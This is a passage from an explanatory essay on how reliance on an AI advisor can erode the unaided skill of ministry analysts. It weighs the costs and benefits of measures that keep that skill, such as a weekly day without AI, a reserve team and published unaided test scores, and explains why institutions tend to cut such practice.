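Šucha proposes a dependency index, for which an institution would regularly run such tests of what its people can do without the system and track the gap between their assisted and unassisted performance. He would also draw a deliberate boundary between the tasks AI may take over and the judgement it must never quietly replace.

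The ministry should publish both its analysts' unaided score and the gap between their scores with and without the advisor. The unaided score shows whether the analysts are getting worse, and the gap shows how much the ministry would lose by withdrawing the advisor. Suppose outside experts grade the ministry's assessments at 80 out of 100 with the advisor and 75 without it. If the scores two years later are 85 and 60, the gap has grown from 5 points to 25 and the analysts have lost skill. If they are 95 and 75, the gap has grown to 20 only because the advisor improved.

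Grading is harder for foreign policy than for flying. The experts doing the grading could use old crises with known outcomes, but experienced analysts would remember some of them. New cases avoid this problem, though the experts would have to judge the analysts' reasoning without knowing what happened next.

### What one day a week would cost

Suppose the ministry's twenty analysts each work 220 days a year, one day in five without the advisor. Together they would work 880 days a year without it, the equivalent of four full-time analysts. The ministry would not lose all of that output, because the analysts would still be working on those days.

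The loss depends on how much faster the advisor makes the analysts. If it multiplies an analyst's output by r, the office loses as much output as 4 × (1 − 1/r) analysts produce when they use it every day. If the advisor doubles output, the loss is two analysts' output. If it saves only 26 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, as British civil servants estimated for their AI assistant, the loss is about a quarter of one analyst's output.

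The same method gives the cost of the other measures. The table is also based on 500 assessments a year and 20 minutes to write down a first judgement on each.

| Measure | Advisor saves 26 minutes a day | Advisor doubles output | Advisor makes output five times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day a week without AI, for everyone | 0.2 analysts | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Three people who never use AI | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
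| A one-week drill each year, for everyone | Almost nothing | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Writing a judgement first | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If an analyst costs the ministry €100,000 a year, the weekly day without AI would cost between about €23,000 and €320,000, or between 1% and 16% of the office's pay bill. This leaves out the harm from a late assessment, which could be much greater in a crisis, and any benefit from better-practised analysts catching mistakes.

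The benefit is harder to estimate. In the invented example used earlier, the analysts delegated 80% of their work and their skill fell from 0.90 to 0.42 in five years. If they did everything themselves one day a week and delegated 80% on the other four, they would delegate 64% overall, and their skill would still fall, but only to 0.54 instead of 0.42. Difficult cases and good feedback might make that day preserve more skill than this calculation assumes, but nobody has measured how much more.

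The reserve team looks like better value for this ministry because it costs less than the weekly day and keeps three people fully able to do the work and teach it. Writing a judgement first takes little enough time that everyone could do it as well.

### Why these measures get cut

An office spends time on practice every week but benefits only if the system fails or has to be withdrawn. If there is a 3% chance each year that a ministry will need to withdraw its AI advisor, a minister who stays for three years has about a 9% chance of facing a withdrawal. More than nine times out of ten, then, the practice would bring no benefit during the minister's term. Over an analyst's thirty-year career, the chance of a withdrawal is about 60%.

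Singh and colleagues built a mathematical model of a firm whose AI outperforms its workers when it functions but sometimes fails. Keeping workers involved lowers output today but builds the skill they need when the AI fails. The firm has less reason to maintain that skill as failures become rarer, and none if the AI never fails, so in the model worker involvement can be highest when the AI is moderately reliable.

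Workers take their skills with them when they leave, so the firm may also be training people for other employers. Singh and colleagues show that this reduces investment when workers care little about what a job teaches them. If workers care a lot, a firm can attract them by offering practice, but it then has reason to invest most in the stronger workers, who value the extra skill most. The weakest workers, whom a firm concerned only with its fallback would train first, may get less practice.

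In a Boston Consulting Group survey cited by Singh and colleagues, more than 60% of business leaders expected deskilling to become a real threat within three to five years. Šucha says most institutions adopting AI have no equivalent of the discipline that keeps pilots flying by hand. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight but not regular unaided practice.

Airlines had the same incentive to economise, and some discouraged manual flying while the FAA was only recommending it. But they can't drop simulator sessions, because a pilot who hasn't done them isn't allowed to fly. A foreign ministry has no regulator to impose such a requirement. A parliament could create a weaker form of it by making the ministry publish its unaided test scores every year and having the national auditor check that the tests took place.
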